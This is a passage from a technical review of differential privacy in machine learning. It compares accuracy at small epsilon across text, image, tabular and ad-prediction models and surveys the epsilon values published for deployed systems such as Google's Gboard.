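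The guarantee covers one X-ray, though, and CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. A patient with four images has ε = 4 when each image has ε = 1. Protecting that patient at ε = 0.5 would require ε of about 0.125 per image.

### Text classification and short texts

Text classifiers lose somewhat more. The next table shows Yu and colleagues' accuracy percentages for RoBERTa-Large with LoRA. The privacy unit is one labelled example.

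| Task | Private examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6.7 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,000 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 104,000 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 96.4 |

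Lowering ε from 6.7 to 1 reduced accuracy by one to three points, often less than the drop from non-private training to ε = 6.7. But the ε = 1 results assume that δ is 1 divided by the number of examples. If δ is a thousand times smaller, the same runs have an ε between 1.6 and 1.8, just outside the top tier of the Google guide. Yu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-Base on MNLI and SST-2 at ε values as low as 0.1. They call the model's accuracy at ε = 0.5 "meaningful" and note that researchers rarely explore such values.

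Rewording the task can recover some of the accuracy lost to private training. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so Li and colleagues turned sentiment classification into the same kind of problem. They added "It is ___" after each film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This raised private accuracy on SST-2 by three to five points, because the model no longer had to learn a new output layer from noisy gradients.

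Researchers still disagree on how large the remaining loss is. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the drop for models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 as modest. *DP-SelFT* (2026) finds that it is often still substantial, and proposes training only the weights that matter most for a task. It selects them using synthetic data that a private procedure generates once, to avoid repeatedly using privacy budget on the selection.

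Some recent results at small ε need checking before anyone relies on them. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa-Base on the same four tasks at ε = 1, 2 and 3, with the data spread over many participants, and reaches 89.2% on QNLI at ε = 2. The noise settings it lists for MNLI range from 0.067 to 0.195. If these are noise multipliers in the usual sense, they are far below the level at which ε starts to grow rapidly, and the true ε would be much larger than reported.

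Most evidence for models that generate text starts at higher values of ε. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) gives 0.5 to 8 as the usual range in language applications, but the best-known generation results are near the top of that range. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-Large on 42,000 examples to turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences. At ε = 6, the model scored 67.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, compared with 72.0 without privacy.

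Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) fine-tunes a newer model with four billion weights to summarise chat conversations, using 14,732 examples. The ROUGE-1 score was 0.341 before fine-tuning, 0.487 after private fine-tuning at ε = 4, and 0.512 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the private model kept about 85% of the gain. By the approximation used earlier for small batches, ε = 0.5 would take roughly four times as much noise. Fine-tuning with that much noise might still give a useful gain, but the tutorial does not test it.

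*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) tests ε as low as 0.5 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight Llama model. A second, smaller model monitors training and adjusts the clipping and noise. Any information it uses from the private gradients must also count towards the privacy budget. The paper evaluates results by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, and good perplexity does not guarantee accurate text.

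### Facts in open-ended text

Krithika Ramesh and colleagues measured factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics, most of which did not exist when GPT-J's pretraining data ended, and 231 new articles on science. The privacy unit was one sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. An automatic checker split the output into individual claims and compared each with the real article.

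| Version of GPT-J | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On the AI topics, fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no improvement over the original model. On science, where GPT-J's pretraining had probably covered many of the concepts, it kept about a third of the gain from non-private fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the one between ε = 16 and no privacy on AI topics was not statistically significant. The checker's results also matched human judgments only moderately well. But human judges found the same pattern. In the better articles on AI topics, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims without privacy and 32% at ε = 16.

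Private fine-tuning left what the model had learned in pretraining intact. On new topics, it spread the model's next-word probabilities over more options, including wrong ones, so the model produced false statements instead of vaguer text. Perplexity did not reflect these errors, and on many science topics the private model had better perplexity than the non-private one but made fewer correct claims.

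Ramesh and colleagues did not go below ε = 8. Reaching ε = 0.5 with the same noise would take at least ten times as much data, and even with that noise, fine-tuning did not improve results on the AI topics.

In the same test, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims about the science articles were supported, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, whose training data predate all of those articles. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, between Gemma 3's 51.9% and GPT-2's 27.7%. The science articles were probably in VaultGemma's pretraining data, but they gave it almost no measurable benefit.

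The definition of differential privacy explains part of this. Suppose a model would give the right answer to some question with probability 0.01% if it had never seen the fact. By group privacy, m training sequences that contain the fact can raise this probability by a factor of at most e^(mε), ignoring δ. Raising it to 50%, a factor of 5,000, takes at least two sequences at ε = 8, nine at ε = 1 and 18 at ε = 0.5. This limit protects one patient's diagnosis, as a hospital would want, but it also prevents the model from reliably learning a drug's side effect that only a few documents mention.

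In practice a fact has to recur far more often than this minimum. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", repeated them between 1 and 60 times in each pass over the data, and trained GPT-2 for 15 passes. Without privacy, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30 the model needed 60 appearances, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 with random weights needed more repetitions than a pretrained one. The invented facts add up to only 580 examples per pass, so these thresholds probably do not apply to a dataset of millions of examples, where larger batches average out more of the noise.

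### Protecting a person instead of an example

Each epsilon so far applies to one image, one sentence pair or one stretch of text. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two ways of protecting all of a person's data, group privacy and user-level training, for models that generate text.

Both need a well-chosen cap on the number of examples per user. Suppose half the users of a forum wrote five posts or fewer and the most active user wrote 10,000. A cap of 10,000 keeps all the data but requires enough noise to hide 10,000 posts. A cap of five needs far less noise but discards most of what the heavy users wrote.

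Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, looked for a way to set the cap on examples per user without training many models. When training samples single examples, the median number of examples per user worked well as the cap. When it samples whole users, they choose the cap with the lowest predicted total noise. They also proved a better conversion from example-level to user-level guarantees. The user-level guarantee weakens almost linearly as the cap rises, rather than exponentially as in earlier calculations.

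In tests that fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow and on news articles, sampling whole users and sampling single examples both beat the pretrained model. Sampling whole users usually did better, but on the news data sampling single examples did better when the privacy requirement was stricter or the computing budget was small. A developer aiming for ε near 0.5 per user therefore has reason to try both. Beating the pretrained model is a low bar, though, and the comparison doesn't show how close either method comes to non-private fine-tuning.

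### Whether public data are really public

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that calling a privately fine-tuned model "privacy-preserving" can mislead people. Much web text is publicly accessible but not meant for everyone. People post contact details for one purpose, and others upload information about them without asking. A large model can memorise and repeat this material. If someone asks why a private model leaked their data, the only possible answer is that their data were not considered worth protecting.

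Yu and colleagues had already replied that the pretrained models are public, so any harm from their release has already happened and private fine-tuning adds little to it. This argument holds for a company that adapts an existing open model. It is weaker when the company pretrains the model itself, or offers it to many users who would never have queried the original. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues at Google (2026) openly state the narrower goal of protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction.

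Developers can also choose pretraining data more carefully, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, for example by using curated sources or text whose writers have consented. Another option is to start from a privately pretrained model such as VaultGemma, although it will be weaker than a comparable model pretrained without differential privacy. Someone with one sequence in VaultGemma's pretraining data and one in a fine-tuning set used at ε = 0.5 would have a total ε of at most 2.5.

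Their second objection, which Cyffers shares, is that the public and "private" data in experiments often overlap. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. The same concern applies to Mehta and colleagues' 82.4% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.01, because the four billion labelled web images used for pretraining surely include most of the same kinds of object. Real private datasets often look less like the pretraining data. On PCam, a medical image test, a large web-trained model without fine-tuning scored 59.6%, barely above guessing.

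Berrada and colleagues' X-ray results are the best evidence against this objection, because pretraining on ordinary photographs helped a great deal even though X-rays look nothing like them. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, 2026) proposes standard tests to settle such questions. The tests use chest X-rays and eye scans at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, with separate results for no public data, ImageNet, a large web collection and unrestricted data. A pretrained model that has seen no private data counts as ε = 0. Private training at ε = 0.5 is worthwhile only if it produces a better result than that model.

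Leakage may also depend on how similar the private data are to the pretraining data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open language model, and ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the fine-tuning data. At ε = 8, the average attack AUC was 0.78 when the texts resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 when they did not. Texts that were in the pretraining data leaked no more than texts that only resembled it.

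Marek and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1 are a reason for some caution about these figures. A guarantee at that ε limits the AUC of any attack to about 0.525, but they measured averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Either the training code did not achieve its stated ε, or something else raised the AUC, such as a difference between the fine-tuning texts and the held-out texts.

The third objection is that the best pretrained models are too large to run on people's own devices, so users must send their private data to a cloud service. Smaller models have since made this less pressing. Google DeepMind's summarisation example needs a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, which a hospital could keep on site.

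### Which tasks have results at ε ≤ 1

The evidence on fine-tuning at small ε is by far the best for classification. Several groups have measured accuracy on photographs at ε = 0.5 or below, using 50,000 to 1.3 million private images. On chest X-rays and short texts, the measured losses at ε = 1 are three to seven points. All of these guarantees protect single examples, and the photograph results rely on pretraining data that probably cover the same subjects.

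For text generation, the only results at ε = 0.5 are perplexity scores. The summaries and table descriptions that scored well came from models fine-tuned at ε of 4 or more, and nobody appears to have measured the factual accuracy of text from privately fine-tuned models below ε = 8. For user-level privacy, which protects all of a person's data together, researchers have shown that private fine-tuning can improve on a pretrained model, but not that it stays close to non-private quality at ε ≤ 1. A company that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on its customers' messages at ε = 0.5 per customer would need both text generation and user-level privacy, the two cases with the least evidence.

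## How simpler models and more regular data change what is feasible

Photograph classifiers keep most of their accuracy at ε = 0.5, while language models barely learn new facts at ε = 8. This difference depends more on how much a model has to learn from the private data, and on how many people's records show each thing it has to learn, than on the number of weights. The best private ImageNet results come from networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Small models and repetitive data help with both factors, and on some ordinary tabular datasets they make ε = 0.5 feasible without any public pretraining.

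### What extra weights cost in theory

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved how much a private model must lose in the worst case. They considered convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, and assumed that no example can make the loss too steep and that the weights stay within a fixed distance of zero. For any (ε, δ)-private method with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which the average loss exceeds the best possible value by at least about

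√d / (εn)

Here d is the number of weights and n is the number of people. The formula leaves out a constant factor. The excess cannot go much above 1, which is about as bad as not training at all.

| Weights | 100,000 people, ε = 8 | 100,000 people, ε = 0.5 | 10 million people, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.006 |

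Lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 raises the bound 16-fold. A developer can offset this with 16 times as many people or a model with 1/256 as many weights. Noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so a better algorithm would not help much on the hardest data. With δ = 0, the bound loses its square root and becomes d/(εn). Training a million weights on data from 100,000 people at ε = 0.5 would then have no useful accuracy guarantee, which is one reason developers accept a small δ.

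In the hard datasets, each person's record is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and the best weights point in the direction of the vectors' sum. A private method has to obscure that sum. If it adds noise of about 1/ε to each coordinate, the noise vector has length about √d/ε. When people's vectors mostly cancel and their sum is at most that long, the noisy sum points in a nearly random direction.

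The bound therefore describes data whose examples barely agree. If most arrows instead point the same way, their sum has a length close to n. The same noise then turns the result by only a small angle, and the excess loss falls to about half the square of the figure in the table. For a million weights, 100,000 people and ε = 0.5, it drops from 0.02 to 0.0002. The excess loss of a large model therefore depends heavily on the data.

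### When extra weights stop mattering

Neural networks are not convex, and fine-tuned networks do far better than the worst case. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu et al., 2022) offers an explanation. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise in every direction, but noise does little harm in directions that barely affect the loss. If the gradients lie almost entirely in a few directions, only the noise in those directions matters.

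They make this precise with a series of numbers G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on. Gₖ is the longest that a gradient can be after removing its part in the k most important directions, and G₀ is its full length. If Gₖ shrinks at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above ½, the excess loss is at most about

G₀D · (√(ln(1/δ)) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights has dropped out. With c = 1, 100,000 people, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bracketed part comes to about 0.002, whether the model has a million weights or a billion. Lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 raises it only about sixfold. The factor D also suggests why public pretraining helps, since a pretrained model probably starts closer to the weights it needs.

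The proof sorts the directions into groups, each about twice as large as the one before. The early groups are small, so little noise falls in them. The later groups are large and contain much more noise, but the gradients there are tiny.

To test whether real fine-tuning behaves this way, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews at ε = 8. They trained about 7 million weights and reached about 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. They then found the 100 strongest directions in the gradients from 2,000 updates and trained again, using only the part of each gradient that lay in those directions but still adding noise across all 7 million weights. Accuracy was as good as before, so nearly all the useful learning had taken place in those 100 directions.

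The experiment tested one model on one easy task, and the theorem covers only convex problems. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not fully confirm the theorem's condition. It also provides little evidence about training from scratch, where networks of similar size lose much more accuracy. A developer training from scratch with a small ε still has good reason to choose a smaller model.

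### Small models on tables

According to the Google guide, shallow networks can work at ε as low as 0.1. The most detailed results for small models come from *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021). An explainable boosting machine predicts by adding up one score per column of a table. For hospital patients, it learns one curve that turns age into a score, another for blood pressure, and so on. Each curve has at most 32 steps, so for a table of incomes with 14 columns, the model learns at most 448 numbers from about 26,000 training rows.

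Training visits each column 300 times. On each visit, the algorithm splits the column's range at random into three groups, computes the average remaining error in each group with noise added, and moves the curve 1% of the way towards correcting that error. It takes the columns in a fixed order and picks the split points at random, so neither choice reveals anything about the data. It can therefore use nine tenths of the privacy budget for the averages and the other tenth for sorting values into bins.

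This works mainly because the groups are large. On the income table, each average covers about 8,700 people. Reaching ε = 0.5 over 4,200 noisy visits takes a σ of roughly 550, so the noise moves each average by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each visit applies only 1% of the correction and the errors partly cancel, so the noise in a finished curve is only about 0.01. These are rough calculations from the published settings. A boosted tree with 31 groups, the limit in the rival method that Nori and colleagues tested, would have about 840 people in each group and ten times the noise in each average.

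The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The privacy unit is one row, and δ is 10⁻⁶.

| What the model predicts | Rows | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 32,561 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Death of a hospital patient | 14,199 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.847 |
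| Customer leaving a phone company | 7,043 | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.848 |

At ε = 0.5 the loss is about 0.05 at most, on datasets that are very small by deep learning standards. Nori and colleagues used default settings throughout, so there was no tuning to add to the privacy loss. On the hospital data at ε = 0.5, an older, looser method of adding up the privacy loss required more noise, which lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.714.

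The other two private methods, boosted trees and logistic regression, performed close to chance at ε = 0.5 on all four tasks. The logistic regression result is weak evidence, since even the non-private version reached only 0.60 on the income table, probably because of its settings.

Predicting quantities went less well, probably because the noise has to cover the whole range of values that one row could have. A yes-or-no answer can change a sum by at most 1, but a house price can change it by hundreds of thousands of dollars, many times a good model's error. For house prices in California, the typical error was about $52,000 without privacy, $73,000 at ε = 8 and $80,000 at ε = 0.5.

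A small model also lets people see the damage that noise does. At ε = 1, the hospital model gave 80-year-olds a considerably lower risk of dying than patients aged 77 or 82, almost certainly because of the noise. A doctor can flatten that dip by hand, or a program can force the curve to rise with age. Neither fix uses the patients' data again, so ε stays the same, but nobody can repair a language model this way.

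*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* claims that risk prediction at ε < 1 is no better than guessing, but does so without testing it. The smallest ε in the study was about 6.6, where the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.65, compared with 0.84 without privacy. Nori and colleagues' AUC of 0.793 for real hospital patients at ε = 0.5 is a counterexample to the general claim.

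Even so, 0.65 at ε = 6.6 is a poor score for a network with only about 2,600 weights trained on very simple data. The dataset had 30,000 synthetic patients with six features each, and fixed rules, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140, determined who was at high risk.

The training settings probably explain much of the loss. Five simulated hospitals each trained on batches of 32 patients. In the main run, at ε ≈ 13.4, σ was 1, so the noise on each weight's average gradient had a standard deviation of 1/32 of the clipping norm. Over 2,600 weights, the noise vector was about 1.6 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. By the full-batch formula, a hospital with 6,000 patients could take 100 steps over all its records at ε = 0.5 with less than half as much noise per step. Nobody has tested whether 100 steps would be enough, but the study does not show that small ε is out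 of reach for such a model.

Even the ε of 13.4 understates the privacy loss for some patients. The calculation assumes 6,000 patients per hospital, but the simulated hospitals had between 1,270 and 13,130. With the same batches of 32, each patient in the smallest hospital is included in training steps far more often, and the approximate formula gives them an ε of around 30.

### What makes data regular

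Private learning is easy when each pattern appears in many people's records, the classes are far apart, and few cases are unique. Card payments mostly fit this description, but web text does not.

A model can learn a pattern at a small ε only if enough people share it. Suppose a hospital uses its whole privacy budget to count how many patients with a certain symptom turned out to have a certain disease. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the noise on that count has a standard deviation of about 10 people at ε = 0.5 and about 0.75 at ε = 8. At ε = 0.5, the noise would hide a count of five patients, but a count of 500 would still be obvious. A model that learns many overlapping patterns has to divide the budget among them, so each pattern needs even more people.

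Separation matters because examples from overlapping classes pull the weights in conflicting directions, so their gradients can cancel. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses a two-layer image network and finds that private training needs a stronger signal (the useful pattern in each image relative to its irrelevant detail) than ordinary training, especially at small ε. The paper also finds that if the network memorises irrelevant detail in ordinary training, it does so in private training too, and then does badly on new images even when its training loss is low.

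Rare cases are the hardest problem. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that the best possible models have to memorise the labels of some of them. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise. This seems like a fault, since the example might be mislabelled.

Feldman starts from the observation that many real datasets have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs might have thousands of sparrows and one photograph each of hundreds of unusual birds. The algorithm cannot tell which of the unusual kinds will appear again, but those that do appear again together make up a noticeable share of future photographs. An algorithm that ignores every one-off example gets all of these wrong, while one that memorises them gets many right and loses little on the rest. The review *SoK*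 (2023) adds that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones are statistically indistinguishable during training, so a developer can't simply keep the former and drop the latter.

Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a model that chooses between ten kinds of bird would name an unusual bird correctly 10% of the time if its photograph were left out of the training data. Ignoring δ, including that photograph can raise this to at most 16.5% at ε = 0.5, 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. If a fifth of future photographs showed birds that appeared only once in the training data, a model at ε = 0.5 could lose about 17 points of accuracy compared with one that memorised them perfectly.

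Real losses are likely to be smaller. According to *SoK*, models probably memorise everything in the tail, but some memorised examples don't help with any test case. Feldman and Zhang later found support for the theory in image classification, and Zheng and Jiang did so for language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the mathematical settings apply to typical datasets, and notes that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, the loss from forbidding memorisation is larger than Feldman's theory predicts.

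More data helps less when the data has a long tail than when it is regular. A larger collection of bird photographs has more examples of the rare species it already had, but it also includes new species that appear only once.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) found that simple linear models on hand-designed image features beat deep networks trained privately from scratch at moderate ε. To outperform the linear models, a deep network needed much more private data or features learned from similar public images. Good features make data more regular by placing images of the same kind close together and different kinds far apart.

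### Ad prediction at ε = 0.5

Online advertising offers the clearest evidence on ε = 0.5 for a large model trained from scratch. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict whether someone will click on an ad, whether a click will lead to a conversion such as a purchase, and how many conversions will follow. For click prediction, they used a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo with about 40 million records of 39 features each. The data for the other two tasks are proprietary.

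The click model has 78 million weights, nearly all in lookup tables that turn each category into a list of numbers. With that many weights and 32 million training records, the √d/(εn) formula gives an excess loss of only about 0.0006 at ε = 0.5. The formula does not strictly apply to neural networks, but as a rough guide it suggests that the dataset is large enough for the model.

The next table shows how much the loss rose compared with the same model trained without privacy.

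| ε | Clicks | Conversions | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 10% | 97% |
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 68% |
| 10 | 6% | 7% | 61% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% | 41% |

For clicks and conversions, the loss is 1 minus the AUC. The non-private click model had an AUC of 0.806, so a 16% increase in loss at ε = 0.5 means an AUC of about 0.774, which still ranks ads well. For conversions, the increase in loss was only four percentage points larger at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 50, which offers no formal protection. As with VaultGemma, most of the increase came from private training itself rather than the choice of ε.

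The 97% for conversion counts is partly an effect of how Denison and colleagues measured it. They scored those predictions with the Poisson loss, e^f − y·f, where y is the true count and e^f is the predicted one. This loss has no natural zero, so a slight worsening can double it if it starts close to zero, and they could not publish the original value. The 97% therefore does not mean that predictions of counts worsened six times as much as predictions of clicks. The two measures also differ, since the AUC depends only on whether ads are in the right order, while the Poisson loss penalises predictions of the wrong size.

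But private training probably did hurt the count model more. Denison and colleagues do not explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. The gradient for each example is proportional to e^f − y, the predicted count minus the true count. If the model predicts 0.1 conversions, an example with none pulls the prediction down with a strength of 0.1, one with a single conversion pulls it up with 0.9, and one with 20 pulls it up with 19.9. Clipping can cut the last pull to the same size as the second, so the model learns to underestimate conversions for the customers who buy most. Raising the clipping norm would preserve the pull but add more noise to every update. For clicks, the difference is never more than 1, so this is rarely a problem. The boosting machines had a similar problem with house prices.

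A developer who doesn't tune the settings for private training could easily conclude that ε = 0.5 doesn't work. In Denison and colleagues' click experiments, reusing the non-private model's optimiser and learning rate gave much worse results than settings tuned for private training. The researchers then varied the clipping norm, batch size and number of passes over the data at ε = 0.5.

| Batch size | Passes | Clipping norm | AUC at ε = 0.5 |
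|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 30 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 30 | 0.769 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 30 | 0.774 |

With a clipping norm of 30 and small batches, the model learned nothing and scored 0.5. With 16 times the batch size and 8 times the passes, it reached 0.774 under the same privacy guarantee. By the formulas in the earlier section on batch size and noise, the larger run had about a fifth as much noise on each average gradient. Most of the improvement did not require the extra computation, because lowering the clipping norm to 1 had already brought the small-batch model to 0.75. The extra computation made it possible to use a high clipping norm, which distorts fewer gradients, and this added another 0.024.

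The final click models trained for 150 passes over the data in batches of 65,536, while the non-private model needed 5 passes, so private training computed 30 times as many gradients. Each took little more work than usual, because the method calculated only the length of each example's gradient and then reweighted the examples in one ordinary gradient computation. With batches of 1,024 or more, it processed examples about as fast as non-private training on the same graphics card.

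The reported ε = 0.5 covers a single record rather than all of a person's data, and it excludes the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning.

### Protecting labels or some features only

An advertiser may already know which ad a person saw and on what site, so only the click or purchase is secret. A developer can then protect only the labels. The simplest method is to apply the coin-flipping survey to the training data. The developer keeps each yes-or-no label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), flips it otherwise, and then trains the model as usual.

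At ε = 3 this flips about 5% of the labels, but at ε = 0.5 it flips 38%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clicks led to a purchase. At ε = 0.5, the altered data would show about 380 purchases, of which only about six were real. Training can correct for the flips on average by scaling up the remaining signal, but at ε = 0.5 this multiplies both the signal and the random error by about four.

Denison and colleagues compared label flipping with DP-SGD on the click data. Label flipping gave better models at large ε, while DP-SGD gave better models at small ε, even though it also protects the features. This is because DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum over a batch of thousands of examples, while flipping adds noise to each label separately. The result therefore applies to label flipping, not to every way of protecting labels. A developer who wants label privacy at ε = 0.5 can use DP-SGD and protect the features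 too, without losing accuracy compared with label flipping.

In an intermediate case, only some features are secret. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ad shown on a news site. The site and the time of day are already known, but whether the person once put the product in a shopping cart on another site is secret. Treating every feature as secret protects some that don't need it, while dropping the secret ones discards information the model could use.

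Their method first trains a reduced model on the known features with flipped labels, then trains the full model on all the features with DP-SGD. The first phase gets 60% of the privacy budget, up to ε = 3, and the second gets the rest. On three ad datasets, one of them with 16 million records, this beat both DP-SGD alone on all the features and label flipping alone on the known features over a wide range of ε. The gain might differ in practice, because on the two public datasets the researchers chose arbitrarily which features to call secret, since nobody outside Criteo knows what the features mean.

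They also tested guarantees for a whole user, and reported the cap on records per person that worked best at each ε.

The two-phase method's advantage was largest at ε of 3 or more. At a total of ε = 0.5, the first phase would use ε = 0.3, which would flip 43% of the labels and leave the reduced model little to learn from.

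## Epsilon values in deployed systems

Denison and colleagues' ad models still ranked ads well at ε = 0.5, but only in experiments, and the privacy guarantee covered only single records. Most published ε values for deployed private systems are larger. Among trained models in everyday use, the smallest published ε covering all the data on a person's device appears to be 0.994, for two of the models behind Google's phone keyboard.

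### What organisations have published

The table separates released statistics, such as counts and averages, from trained models. Most of the figures for statistics come from Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The years and the details of Microsoft's model come from Khavkin and Toch's survey, *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*. The figures for Gboard, Google's keyboard, come from the company's own publications. A dash means that these sources do not give the figure, or that ρ needs no δ.

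| Type | System | Year | ε or ρ | δ | Privacy unit | Adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | US 2020 census, redistricting data | 2021 | ρ = 2.63 | – | person | replace-one |
| Statistics | Apple, new words for keyboard suggestions | 2017 | ε = 16 | 0 | one user's data for a day | replace-one |
| Statistics | Apple, popular emojis | 2017 | ε = 4 | 0 | one user's data for a day | replace-one |
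| Statistics | Facebook, movement maps | 2020 | ε = 2 | 0 | one user's data for a day | – |
| Statistics | Google, community mobility reports | 2020 | ε = 2.64 | 0 | one user's data for a day | – |
| Statistics | Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 2021 | ε = 0.2 | 0 | user | – |
| Statistics | Wikipedia page views | 2023 | ρ = 0.015 (ε ≈ 1) | 10⁻⁷ | one user's data for a day | – |
| Model | Microsoft, suggested replies | 2020 | ε = 4 | 10⁻⁷ | one user's data for six months | – |
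| Model | Gboard, next word, Spanish in Spain | 2022 | ρ = 0.81 (ε = 8.9) | 10⁻¹⁰ | device | zero-out |
| Model | Gboard, next word, several languages | 2023 | ρ = 0.25 to 1.86 | – | device | zero-out |
| Model | Gboard, next word, Portuguese in Brazil and Spanish in Latin America | 2024 | ρ = 0.0143 (ε = 0.994) | 10⁻¹⁰ | device | zero-out |
| Model | Gboard, re-ranking of typed words, eight models | 2024–25 | ε = 1.23 to 11.58 | 10⁻¹⁰ | device | zero-out |
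| Model | Gboard, English, trained in secure hardware | 2026 | ρ = 0.215 | – | device | – |

Apple's values are large partly because each phone adds noise to its own report before sending it, so the report gets no protection from being mixed with other people's. Any report must also be plausible whatever the true answer was, which amounts to replace-one adjacency. For new words, Apple states a guarantee of ε = 8 per report. Phones can send two such reports a day, so Ted doubles the figure to 16 per day.

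The census row covers only the first of six releases from the same census. Their ρ values range from about 2.5 to 19.8 and add up, so a person whose data went into all six would have a total ρ of about 55.

Microsoft's broadband map reached ε = 0.2 per user because it needed only two sets of counts from a very large number of users. Gboard's models are the best documented among trained models in working products.

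### Training on phones that nobody can sample

Google trains Gboard's language models by federated learning. Each phone computes an update from the text typed on it and sends only that update to a server, which combines updates from thousands of phones in each round. Clipping limits the size of each phone's update and the server adds noise, so the privacy guarantee covers everything typed on one device, but it is weaker for someone who types on two.

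Standard DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from sampling examples at random. Google cannot sample phones this way because a phone takes part only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so the server has to accept whichever phones are available. Without random sampling, adding independent noise in each round gives weak privacy unless the noise is very large.

Google's solution is DP-FTRL (short for "follow the regularised leader"), a family of methods that correlate the noise across rounds. In the simplest kind of training, the current model depends only on the running total of all updates. Correlated noise can partly cancel in that total instead of accumulating as independent noise does.

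The first version arranged the rounds in a binary tree. With eight rounds, the server adds noise to the total of each single round, each pair (1–2, 3–4 and so on), each group of four, and all eight. The running total after round 7 is the sum of three noisy totals, for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, instead of seven noisy updates. But a phone that took part in round 3 affects four totals, so each total needs twice the noise that would hide the phone in a single round.

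Over eight rounds, the tree can leave more noise in the running total than fresh noise does, 3.5 units compared with 2.6. Over 2,048 rounds, the tree's noise is at most about 11.5 units, compared with about 45 for fresh noise. These figures assume that each phone takes part once.

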